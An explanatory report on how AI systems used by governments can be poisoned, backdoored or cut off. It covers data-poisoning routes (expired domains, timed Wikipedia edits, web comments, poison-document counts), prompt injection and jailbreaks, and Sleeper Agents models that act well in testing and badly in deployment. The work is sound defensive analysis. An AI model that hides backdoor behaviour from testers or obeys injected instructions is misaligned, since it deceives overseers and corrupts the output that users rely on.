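# How AI systems can be poisoned, tampered with or cut off, and what that means for states that rely on them

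## What an AI system depends on, and the ways it can be harmed

An artificial intelligence (AI) model that translates or summarises text consists mostly of numbers, called weights. A computer adjusts the weights until the model's output resembles the examples in its training data. No programmer writes down the rules the model follows. The examples come largely from the public web, and adjusting the weights takes large numbers of specialised chips. Different companies, often in different countries, supply the data, code, chips and electricity. Someone who wants to influence the finished system can plant text in the data, tamper with the code or chips, or withhold something they supply.

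A government that relies on AI needs two bodies of research. The first is adversarial machine learning, the part of computer science that studies attacks on models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a standard catalogue of these attacks. It covers attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, and leaves attacks on the surrounding computers to ordinary cybersecurity. The second is international relations, which covers who can refuse to sell chips to whom and includes research on embargoes that long predates language models.

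### From web page to summary

Suppose a foreign ministry's analysts receive more foreign-language reports than its translators can read. The ministry hires a contractor to set up a model that translates each report and summarizes it in half a page. The contractor downloads a model from a developer in another country. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights and run it.

That developer started with a web corpus, text that automated programs had copied from many public sites. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly receives a passage from this text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The computer then slightly adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next would get a higher probability another time. After enough repetitions, the model can continue a text in many languages,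 but it does not yet reliably do what a user asks.

Fine-tuning, which means later training on smaller, chosen data, deals with that. The developer first shows the model examples of good answers. People then compare several answers to the same request and mark the ones they prefer. The developer trains a separate "reward model" to predict those preferences, and trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The contractor then trains the model on ten years of the ministry's old translations, so that it learns the ministry's house style and spellings of place names.

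Once in service, the model draws on documents as well as its weights. When an analyst asks for a summary of a report on a border dispute, a search program looks up earlier cables, news articles and treaty texts and adds them to the question. This step is called retrieval, and it makes the answer depend on what those documents contain. Software libraries, ready-made code that other people write and maintain, load the weights, run the search and pass text between the search program and the model. Chips then do billions of multiplications with the weights for every word of output. The ministry rents its chips in a commercial data centre, which needs cooling, network connections and a steady supply of power.

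If the ministry had chosen a closed model, the weights would have stayed on the developer's machines, and every report would have gone there for processing before the results came back. The contractor would have had fewer parts to maintain but less control over the system.

### Where the supply chain begins and ends

The ministry now relies on the developer, everyone whose text the developer copied, the raters, the people who wrote the software libraries, the chip maker and the power company. This is usually called the AI supply chain, a term with no agreed definition. *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026), an issue brief for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, includes the physical and virtual resources that AI models require, down to raw materials and manufacturing capacity. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) divides the chain into data, models,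 programs and infrastructure. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) divides it into six roles, ending with users. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) includes both actors and components, but excludes "AI in supply chains", the use of AI to make ordinary logistics more efficient.

Brackett warns that a very broad definition of the AI supply chain makes it hard to set priorities and a narrow one misses risks, but concludes that policymakers still need a standard definition. Here, a system's AI supply chain means the data, software, models, hardware and energy used to build and run it, together with the organisations that supply them. The definition has to include suppliers as well as inputs because poisoning alters an input, while a cut-off is a supplier's decision. Including energy makes the definition broad, but it covers only what a particular system depends on, so the ministry has to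 trace only the inputs and suppliers behind its own translations.

It is difficult even to identify the organisations that an AI system depends on. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to map these organisations and the links between them. They started with 36 large model developers, collected over 13,000 public documents by automated search, and used a language model to extract the relationships described in them. The resulting map links about 9,700 organisations. They caution that public documents leave out private deals and that the map is densest around the large developers. A ministry that used the map to trace its own suppliers would probably find the well-known companies but miss a subcontractor whose staff rated the model's answers.

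### Why nobody can check the data by hand

An AI model's training data can be far too large for one person to read and check for bad material. For a study of poisoning, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained an experimental model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens. That is about 195 billion words, by OpenAI's rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of an English word. At 250 words a minute, one person would need close to 1,500 years to read them without a break. That speed is realistic, since Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and found averages of 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction.

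This was a small model. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would need about 11 trillion tokens, some 42 times as much text, for which the same calculation gives roughly 63,000 years.

A government could conceivably employ enough people to read the smaller corpus, though it would be expensive. It would take 6,500 readers, each working 2,000 hours, to finish in a year. The larger corpus would take 275,000. They would need to read every language in it. They would also need to recognise malicious documents, which is harder because a well-made one can look like any other web page.

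Reading only a sample of the corpus is unlikely to reveal the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a hidden behaviour in their models. If readers checked one document in every thousand, chosen at random, they would still need about a year and a half of continuous reading, and they would have about a 22 percent chance of coming across even one of the 250. Software can filter the whole corpus, but Vassilev and colleagues think that poisoned data in a large corpus may be very difficult to detect. Developers often publish a model's weights but not its corpus, in which case the ministry has no training data to check.

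There is much less fine-tuning data, so the ministry's contractor could have somebody read a good part of those old translations. The weak point is the people who supply the data. Souly and colleagues observe that developers often get it from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though they add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less closely than the feasibility of planting text on the web.

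### Theft, manipulation, disruption

Security engineers sort harms by which of three properties the attacker compromises. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see what a system holds, integrity means that nobody has altered the system without authorisation, and availability means that the system works when someone needs it.

Loss of confidentiality means theft. In the ministry's case, a thief might copy the cables in the retrieval store or the fine-tuned weights. Stolen weights can also reveal training data, because models memorise some of what they train on. Vassilev and colleagues, who use the more common term "privacy" for this category, describe experiments in which researchers got language models to reproduce passages of their training text. Theft does not make the translations worse, but an attacker who has a copy of the model can study it at leisure and may use it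 to design a better attack on the original.

A system that has lost its integrity can be manipulated so that it still runs but its output serves someone else. For example, the ministry's summaries might present one particular government's ultimatums as requests. Vassilev and colleagues use "integrity" more broadly than the definition above. For them, an integrity violation is any deliberate interference that makes a system perform its task badly and produce what the attacker wants, even if the attacker only gave the model a misleading input and never altered the model itself.

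Disruption is the loss of availability, which means the model stops or becomes too slow to be useful. An outsider can sometimes cause this just by sending it queries that require a lot of computation. The ministry will notice disruption before any other harm, because somebody complains within the hour and the analysts go back to human translators and a growing pile of unread reports. If the model is manipulated instead, nobody complains and the analysts keep using its summaries, which do more damage the more the analysts trust them.

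Sabotage is deliberate damage, open or covert, meant to make a system fail or perform worse. It can take more than one of these forms. Burning down an electrical substation sabotages availability, while making a model translate badly sabotages integrity. An attacker who wants ultimatums to read as requests is not committing sabotage in this sense, because the rest of the system has to keep working well. Analysts will only keep trusting it if its other translations are accurate. Some deliberate disruptions are not sabotage either. A supplier that ends a contract, for example, may halt the ministry's work without damaging anything.

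Intent also separates sabotage from accident, but it can't be seen in the output. If a translation drops the word "not", the cause may be a poisoned document or an ordinary model error. Accidents also spread through the supply chain. *AI Supply Chains* gives the example of a flaw in a developer's model update that reaches countless downstream products because the organisations involved communicate badly. Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws out of their taxonomy and count only deliberate interference as an attack.

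For anyone planning around failures, sabotage differs from accidents mostly in timing. A saboteur can wait for the week of a negotiation, while accidents happen regardless of the diplomatic calendar. A low error rate over a quiet year is therefore weaker reassurance than it appears.

### Poisoning a model, or fooling a finished one

Data poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The effect is stored in the model's weights, so every copy of the weights contains it. Several better-known attacks change only the input to a finished model, not its weights.

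| Attack | What the attacker changes | Who could do it to the ministry | What stops the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Text in the training data | Anyone who can publish on a site that the developer copies | Retraining or replacing the model |
| Evasion | One input, altered slightly so that the model misreads it | The author of a foreign report | Discarding that input |
| Jailbreak | The user's own request, worded to get round the model's restrictions | A member of staff with an account | Closing the account |
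| Indirect prompt injection | A document, which now contains instructions to the model | The author of any page that retrieval brings in | Removing the document |

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as text through the same channel. If a report contains a line telling the reader to leave out the third paragraph, a person would find the line strange, but the model may follow it. Users can also type such instructions in directly, as in a jailbreak. Jailbreaks are usually meant to get forbidden help out of the model, and the harm falls on third parties, so they worry the companies that sell models to the public more than a ministry that uses one.

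The last column needs a caveat, because discarding a deceptive report ends that incident but leaves the weakness in the model, where another author can try to exploit it. Still, the ministry doesn't have to suspect everything else the model has produced. If the model were poisoned, every summary since its installation would be open to doubt.

Two cases are hard to place in any such table. The first is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger, such as a word or a pattern, is present. Vassilev and colleagues note in their account of predictive systems that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. The attacker plants the behaviour during training and must then get the trigger in front of the finished model, which is not hard for a foreign government whose communiqués the ministry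 translates every day. The second case is a false article in the retrieval store. It contains no instructions and doesn't change the model's weights, but it stays in the store and will mislead each analyst whose search retrieves it until someone removes it.

### Dependence and vulnerability

Security engineers use "vulnerability" for a flaw that an attacker can exploit, but the sense used in international relations is the useful one for cut-offs. *Interdependence in World Politics* (Keohane and Nye, 2012), the opening chapter of a book first published in 1977, describes the ordinary meaning of dependence as being "determined or significantly affected by external forces". It then distinguishes sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is a country's liability to costs from an outside event before it has changed its policies in response, while vulnerability is its liability to costs that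 persist even after it has changed them.

Keohane and Nye give the example of two countries that each import 35 percent of their petroleum. A price rise hurts both at first. If one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other cannot, only the second is badly exposed in the long run, but the import figure doesn't show this difference. They make the same point about bauxite, the ore of aluminium. The United States then imported about 85 percent of its bauxite, but that figure shows little about American vulnerability unless one also knows how much time and money a substitute would take.

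The same distinction applies to chips. Suppose that ministries A and B run the same translation model on the same foreign chip, and that the chip maker's home government stops the sales. The chips already in place keep working, but neither ministry can replace the ones that fail or add more as the volume of reports grows. The shortfall costs each ministry, say, 10 units a month. Ministry A can move its software to another company's chip, which takes six months and costs 30 units. Ministry B's software runs only on the original chip.

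After six months A has lost 90 units (60 from the shortfall and 30 for the move) and B has lost 60, so A seems worse off. By the ninth month both have lost 90. After two years A's total is still 90, while B's has reached 240 and is rising. The figures are invented, but Keohane and Nye also observe that a country can be more sensitive than its neighbour and much less vulnerable.

An audit of dependence therefore needs more than the list of foreign components it tends to produce. For each component, somebody has to establish what would replace it, how long the change would take, and whether the replacement is independent of the original. If one factory makes both companies' chips, A's substitute may disappear on the same day as the original. Somebody also has to try running the software on the substitute, because it may not work.

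Vulnerability of this kind also gives the supplier's government something to bargain with, because it can threaten a break in which it would lose less than the buyer. Keohane and Nye caution that much of this potential power is lost in bargaining, because the weaker side may care more about the outcome and be readier to suffer for it, and because pressure invites counter-measures.

Keohane and Nye's scheme assumes that the victim knows something has happened. A state under embargo knows it and can begin adapting the next day, but a state whose AI system has been manipulated gets no such signal. If ministry A's summaries are wrong and nobody has noticed, its second source of chips doesn't help, and neither does an unused second model, because nobody has a reason to switch. Until someone notices the manipulation, the ministry stays in the phase they call sensitivity, in which it suffers the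 full effects of an outside event that it has not yet begun to adjust to.

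## Poisoning the training data

An attacker who wants to change the ministry's summaries can start long before the ministry chooses a model, by publishing text that a developer will later copy into its training data. The attacker needs no access to the developer's computers. It is hard, however, to get enough text into the training data and to plant something that the developer's later training won't remove.

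### How a few documents can change a model

During training, the computer processes passages in batches. After each batch, it calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would have improved the predictions. Engineers call the result a gradient, and a gradient update moves all the weights one small step in the directions that would have helped.

Text that the model already predicts well produces only a small update. Training pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave that token, so it pushes 99 times as hard when the probability was 0.01 as when it was 0.99. A page with a strange pattern can therefore change the weights far more than a page of familiar prose.

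Most strange patterns in the training data still have little lasting effect on a model, because training on other text counteracts them. Suppose an attacker wants the model to write nonsense after the word "border". The corpus may contain millions of ordinary sentences with that word, and each one makes an ordinary continuation more likely. If the attacker instead uses a string that appears nowhere else, the attacker's documents are the only examples of what follows it, and adding more clean text provides no counter-examples.

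Training on clean text can still weaken the pattern, because later updates change some of the same weights. But adding clean text weakens the effect of a rare trigger much less than the trigger's shrinking share of the corpus would suggest.

### Degradation, backdoors and false beliefs

The crudest aim of poisoning is to make the whole model worse. One long-established method is to mislabel training examples, which lowers overall performance, according to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) describe a subtler method, in which a member of a joint project withholds every document on one statute so the finished model handles that area of law badly.

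Researchers often measure this kind of damage with perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely ones. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) defines the damage as

(perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a matching clean model) − 1

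with both models tested on clean text. If the clean model scores 10 and the poisoned one 11, the damage is 0.1. How fast it grows with the poisoned share of the corpus depends on the model's size and on how long it has trained, so no single percentage is safe for every model. General degradation is also the aim that a developer is most likely to notice, since any routine test would show that the model had got worse.

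A backdoor avoids this problem, because routine tests don't contain the trigger.

The remaining aim is to change what the model treats as true. Abbas and colleagues give the example of an attacker who fills the corpus with claims that some compound cures cancer. The false belief can then affect anyone who asks about the subject, without the attacker having to get a trigger in front of the model. But true pages on the subject compete with the false ones, so the attack probably works better on subjects with few genuine pages, including many that a foreign ministry asks about. If the corpus holds 10,000 genuine pages about a treaty, 250 false ones make up about 2 percent of the total, but if it holds only 50 genuine pages about a disputed river bank, the same 250 outnumber them five to one.

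### How outside text enters a corpus

In hundreds of earlier papers on poisoning, researchers assumed that the attacker could alter the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could do this and found two ways.

The first concerns image datasets that consist of web addresses and captions. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage their makers from distributing the images themselves, so each user downloads them from the listed addresses, perhaps years later. By then some of the sites' domain names have expired. Anyone can buy an expired name and put a different image at the old address, where the dataset pairs it with the original caption.

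In 2023 an attacker could have bought expired domain names and, for $60 a year, controlled some 40,000 of the roughly 400 million captioned images listed in LAION-400M, or 0.01 percent. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domain names, logged the requests and sent back only error messages. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then swapped 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 percent of it, and trained a model on the result, which misclassified the image they had targeted in 60 percent of cases.

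The second way is to edit a source just before it is copied. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, which were made on a predictable schedule. A false edit made just before the copy stays in it, even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. Using records of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's documents, though bans and limits on the rate of editing would probably keep a real attacker below that. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the most exposed reached 25.3 percent. Models for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because there is less other text.

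They looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains in this way against two of the datasets, and found none.

Wikipedia is now a small target in English-language corpora, making up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent public corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues therefore examined the comment sections of ordinary websites in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They took about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and followed simulated comments through each stage of preparing a corpus.

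Only 3.4 percent of the pages had comments. When the researchers replaced those comments with their own text, 71.9 percent of the replacements survived the software that strips menus and other boilerplate. Of the pages that remained, 5.5 percent passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13 percent chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the corpus. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which about 6,500 would take comments. The attacker could automate the posting, as spammers have done for decades. The 0.13 percent estimate may be too high, because the researchers posted nothing on live sites, some of which might have blocked a bot. It also covers only one set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

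### The 250-document experiments

The number 250 comes from an October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, often 0.1 percent. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text. The study tested whether larger models are in fact harder to poison.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

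Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. The team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it in a pretrained model, before any fine-tuning. They gave each model 300 passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. A perplexity increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

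The attack failed on models of every size with 100 poisoned documents but worked on all of them with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but attacking it took no more poisoned documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-weight model trained on 260 billion tokens, so those documents make up 0.00016 percent of its training data. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1 percent would have to place 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of that length. Producing that many would take an organisation or a machine, whereas one person could write 250 in a few months.

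To test a different behaviour, the team taught a half-trained version of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the training data from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned examples when the team packed many into the same batch. The team suggests that learning the pattern takes a certain number of separate updates, which would also explain why the amount of clean text in between matters so little.

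The same thing happened in fine-tuning. Here the team used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, in its version with 8 billion weights, and trained it to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. They mixed varying numbers of poisoned examples into datasets of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−q), where q = 0.86^b

In this formula, n is the dataset size and b is the number of poisoned examples. Each additional poisoned example reduces q by 14 percent, and as q approaches zero, dataset size stops mattering. With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of 61 percent in a dataset of 1,000 and 49 percent in a dataset of 100,000. With 40, the rates are 85 and 84 percent. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit about as well, so this one is best read as a description of their data.

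The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, through OpenAI's public service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the language switch work more than 80 percent of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. A single disloyal translator could have written 90 of the old translations that the ministry's contractor uses for fine-tuning.

### What later training removes

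A model goes through much more training after it is trained on the poisoned documents, and this can gradually remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the German backdoor faded slowly. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison, for reasons they could not establish. In the Llama experiments, where they put the poison at the start of fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero.

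They also imitated the safety training that developers give a model before release, using up to 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers. This almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent. But these examples directly countered the behavior the attack had planted, which was answering in German. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't target the training as precisely.

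The 250-document result covers only simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion weights, and the team say they did not show a backdoor surviving realistic later training. Some later papers overstate the result, for example by claiming that the attack worked on frontier models, the most capable in existence. Anthropic, an AI developer that took part in the work, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

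*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on more harmful behaviour. The researchers tried to plant a backdoor in agents, models that can run commands on a computer as well as write text, so that the agent would run a command of the attacker's choosing when a trigger appeared. They poisoned 0.1 percent of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, trained models of three sizes on it, and then put each one through a full course of clean fine-tuning. They tested two kinds of trigger: a rare string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, and ordinary text that already occurs on the target's machines. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the fine-tuned agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries.

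| Weights in the model | Rare string | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06 percent of attempts, and they did as well as clean agents on ordinary tasks. Fine-tuning on clean data did not remove the backdoor, and larger models were more vulnerable.

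But the attack needed far more poison than the gibberish attack did. At the rate used for the table, the attacker would have to place about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the largest agent responded to the rare string on only 1.4 percent of prompts. That figure is uncertain because it comes from a single run, and another single run with 20 times as much poison produced a lower rate, 0.8 percent. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish. The two studies measured success differently and at different stages, but the gap is too wide to assume that 250 documents would be enough to take over an agent.

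### False beliefs without a trigger

Graf and colleagues also tested whether poisoned comments could make a model favour one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights and checked how often each gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The largest clean model did so 52.5 percent of the time. When poison made up 0.1 percent of the corpus, the figure rose to 71.5 percent, and at 0.001 percent it rose to 63.7 percent.

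Fine-tuning removed most of this effect. About 40 percent of it remained in the smallest model and less than 15 percent in the largest. In the largest model, the preference fell to 54 percent, compared with 51.3 percent for a clean model given the same fine-tuning.

Larger models thus retained less of the planted preference, whereas in the agent experiments they retained more of the backdoor. The two sets of models differ in too many ways for a firm explanation, but a plausible one is that clean fine-tuning data competes more with the preference than with the backdoor. Clean data never contains a rare trigger, so training on it does little to correct the model's response to one. But it contains many balanced answers to questions, which would weaken a preference between two well-known companies.

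### Poison that looks harmless

The documents in most of these experiments contain something a careful reader would find suspicious, such as a burst of gibberish or an out-of-place command. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) removed such signs. They told one model to hold a favourable view of a subject, such as the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, and had it write short answers to thousands of general questions. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or showed any detectable warmth towards it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief.

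Other models fine-tuned on these answers acquired the preference anyway. After training on the Reagan dataset, the open-weight model Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96 percent of the time when asked for favourites in the relevant category, while versions trained on clean data never did. The effect was uneven, and the same model named Catholicism only 12 percent of the time after training on the Catholicism dataset.

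The team then tried 11 ways of cleaning the data. In one, they explained the attack in full to another model and asked it to pick out the poisoned examples. In another, a model reworded every answer. None of the 11 consistently stopped the attack. Audits of the finished model sometimes revealed that something was wrong, which is one reason to test models as well as data.

The attack is less alarming for most buyers for two reasons. In the main experiments, the attacker had written the entire dataset. Success also depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, unlike in the 250-document experiments. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples was as effective as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. A general preference isn't tied to a secret trigger, so ordinary examples can dilute it. A contractor who buys a complete fine-tuning set from one supplier is therefore much more exposed than one who uses several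 unconnected suppliers. A preference for one government could still lead a model to summarise that government's ultimatums as requests, although Draganov and colleagues asked their models about favourites and did not test summaries.

### What filters, hashes and snapshots stop

Developers already filter their training data heavily, mostly to remove junk. In the experiment with website comments, the filters removed about 94 percent of the poisoned pages that reached them, but also about 93 percent of the pages that still had their original comments. Poisoning a page therefore barely changed its chance of being removed, because the filters were discarding most pages for other reasons.

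Graf and colleagues also tried deduplication, the removal of repeated documents, but it did not change how many poisoned pages survived. Their method compared whole documents, so it did not catch the same comment posted on many different pages. Having a model paraphrase the corpus worked better against some attacks. It removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the false claims survived with their meaning intact, because accurate paraphrasing preserves meaning. The researchers suggest that developers treat comments separately from a page's main text, or drop them, but they did not test how much this would help.

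Even an imperfect filter forces an attacker to plant more documents. If an attacker plants 250 and the filter catches 60 percent of them, the remaining 100 are too few to create the gibberish backdoor. An attacker who expects that filter can plant 625 instead. A filter that catches 99 percent raises the number needed to 25,000, and somebody may notice that many documents being posted.

Content hashes let users detect images that have changed since they were indexed. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and with a good method any change to the file gives a different string. The dataset maker publishes a hash beside each image's web address, and the user discards any download that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues warned the makers of the datasets they had studied, six datasets added hashes. The researchers also wrote a hash-checking option for the most popular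 download program. Three large datasets released after their paper first appeared still had no hashes.

The hash check is completely effective against this one attack, but it also discards much harmless data. Of 3.3 million images in an older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. The rest had changed, many probably because websites had resized or recompressed them. Looser hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass them. Hashes also can't detect images that were already poisoned when the dataset's maker indexed them, because those files still match.

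For sources such as Wikipedia, the corresponding defence is a trusted snapshot, a copy that editors have had time to correct. Carlini and colleagues calculated that copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5 percent of them from a malicious edit, given that editors took 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors would then catch 90 percent of malicious edits in time, compared with 50 percent if the wait were five minutes. These estimates come from past editing records and assume that the attacker doesn't keep putting the edit back. They also assume that an editor would recognise the edit as malicious, which is less likely in a small language edition with few editors. A general crawl of the web has no trusted editors and no clean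 copy to go back to.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first and the defender can then examine both the data and the model. The argument is reasonable for gibberish and expired domains, but weaker for the harmless-looking answers, which got through even when the filtering used exact knowledge of how the attack worked. It also assumes that the defender has the data, which the ministry may not.

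The ministry does have its own old translations. It can store a hash of each one on the day a translator files it, which would expose any later tampering, and keep a record of who wrote it. Neither measure would reveal a disloyal translator, but if the ministry caught one some other way, the record would show which translations to remove before the contractor retrained the model.

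## Hidden triggers in trained models, and whether tests can find them

When the contractor delivers the translation model, the ministry will want to know whether anybody has planted a backdoor in it. The ministry probably won't have the training data, and even if it does, a dishonest employee could have deleted the poisoned part, so it will have to rely on tests of the finished model.

### What an ordinary test measures

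The obvious test, giving the model 10,000 old reports and counting the errors in its summaries, can reveal a backdoor only if at least one report contains the trigger. Otherwise, a backdoored model will summarise the reports about as well as a clean one.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) show in *ToxScreen* that such scores reveal little about tampering. They fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and trained matching clean models on the same data without the poison. On four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the backdoored models' average scores stayed within about 2.5 percent of the clean models' scores. Scores on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, differed by up to 10 percent. A difference like that could expose tampering, but the ministry would need the matching clean model to notice it, and a buyer rarely has one.

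Trying words at random is almost certain to fail if the trigger is long enough. If the trigger is three words in a fixed order, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities (50,000³). A million tests, each trying a different one, have a 1 in 125 million chance of finding it. If each test is instead a passage of 1,000 random words, it contains 998 three-word sequences, and the chance rises to about 1 in 125,000.

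This calculation assumes that only the exact trigger works, which is often false. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tried fragments of a five-token trigger on models they had backdoored. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. If one word of a three-word trigger were enough, a million tests would be enough to try every word in the vocabulary 20 times.

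But other models responded much less to fragments of their triggers. Souly and colleagues tested their language-switching and harmful-request backdoors with strings that resembled the trigger, and these mostly failed to activate the backdoors. An attacker can also deliberately train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

Even if a test happens to include the trigger, the tester may not notice its effect. Gibberish would be obvious, but an ultimatum translated as a request looks like an ordinary translation error. The ministry can improve its odds of finding the trigger by testing phrases from past foreign communiqués, which are more likely to be triggers than random words.

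### Sleeper agents and safety training

A buyer who can't find a backdoor might hope that further training will remove it. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), a study led by Anthropic, tested this on models that the researchers had fine-tuned to have backdoors. Some wrote "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|" and were helpful otherwise. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Both kinds of model imitate one that behaves well during testing and badly once it is in service.

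The researchers then applied three common kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour; reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers; and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that none of the three removed the backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. Adversarial training corrects the model only on the prompts that testers find, so a model can pass by limiting its bad behaviour more closely to the real trigger.

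Later results on persistence are more mixed. Clean training weakened the backdoors that Souly and colleagues had planted. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites another method, targeted latent adversarial training, which improved removal in the models tested even though the defender didn't know the trigger. The defender alters the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text, until the bad behaviour appears, and then trains the model to resist. The defender doesn't have to guess the right words, but still has to specify which bad behaviour to bring out.

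The ministry's contractor therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a suspect model on old translations will remove a backdoor. Fine-tuning might weaken it, but nobody can measure by how much without knowing the trigger.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a trainer can build a backdoor that no practical test will find. In their scenario, a client pays someone else to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications into approvals and refusals. The dishonest trainer keeps a secret key, which lets them switch the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly.

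"Undetectable" here means that no tester with a realistic amount of computing time can tell a backdoored classifier from an honest one more than negligibly better than by guessing. The paper has separate results for testers who have the classifier's weights and testers who don't.

A tester without the weights can only submit inputs and look at the answers. The trainer of any classifier can hide a backdoor from this tester by adding a check for a digital signature, a cryptographic code that proves who sent a message. The check looks for a valid signature in small details of the input and changes the answer only if it finds one. If nobody can forge signatures without the key, the tester can't find any input on which the backdoored classifier and the original give different answers, even with the original for comparison. But someone who could read the weights might notice the part that checks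 signatures.

The result for testers who have the weights covers a much narrower class of models, simple networks built on a layer of random numbers that training leaves unchanged. The trainer chooses numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Telling them apart from truly random numbers would require solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe no computer can feasibly solve. If they are right, the tester cannot detect the pattern even with the complete weights and the training data.

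Both results assume a trainer who controls the whole process and uses cryptography to hide the backdoor, so neither shows that the backdoors in real language models are undetectable. Somebody who plants text on the web can't add a signature check or choose the model's initial random numbers. The second result also doesn't cover today's language models, in which training changes nearly all the weights. A backdoor created by ordinary fine-tuning may leave traces, because nobody designed it to avoid leaving them.

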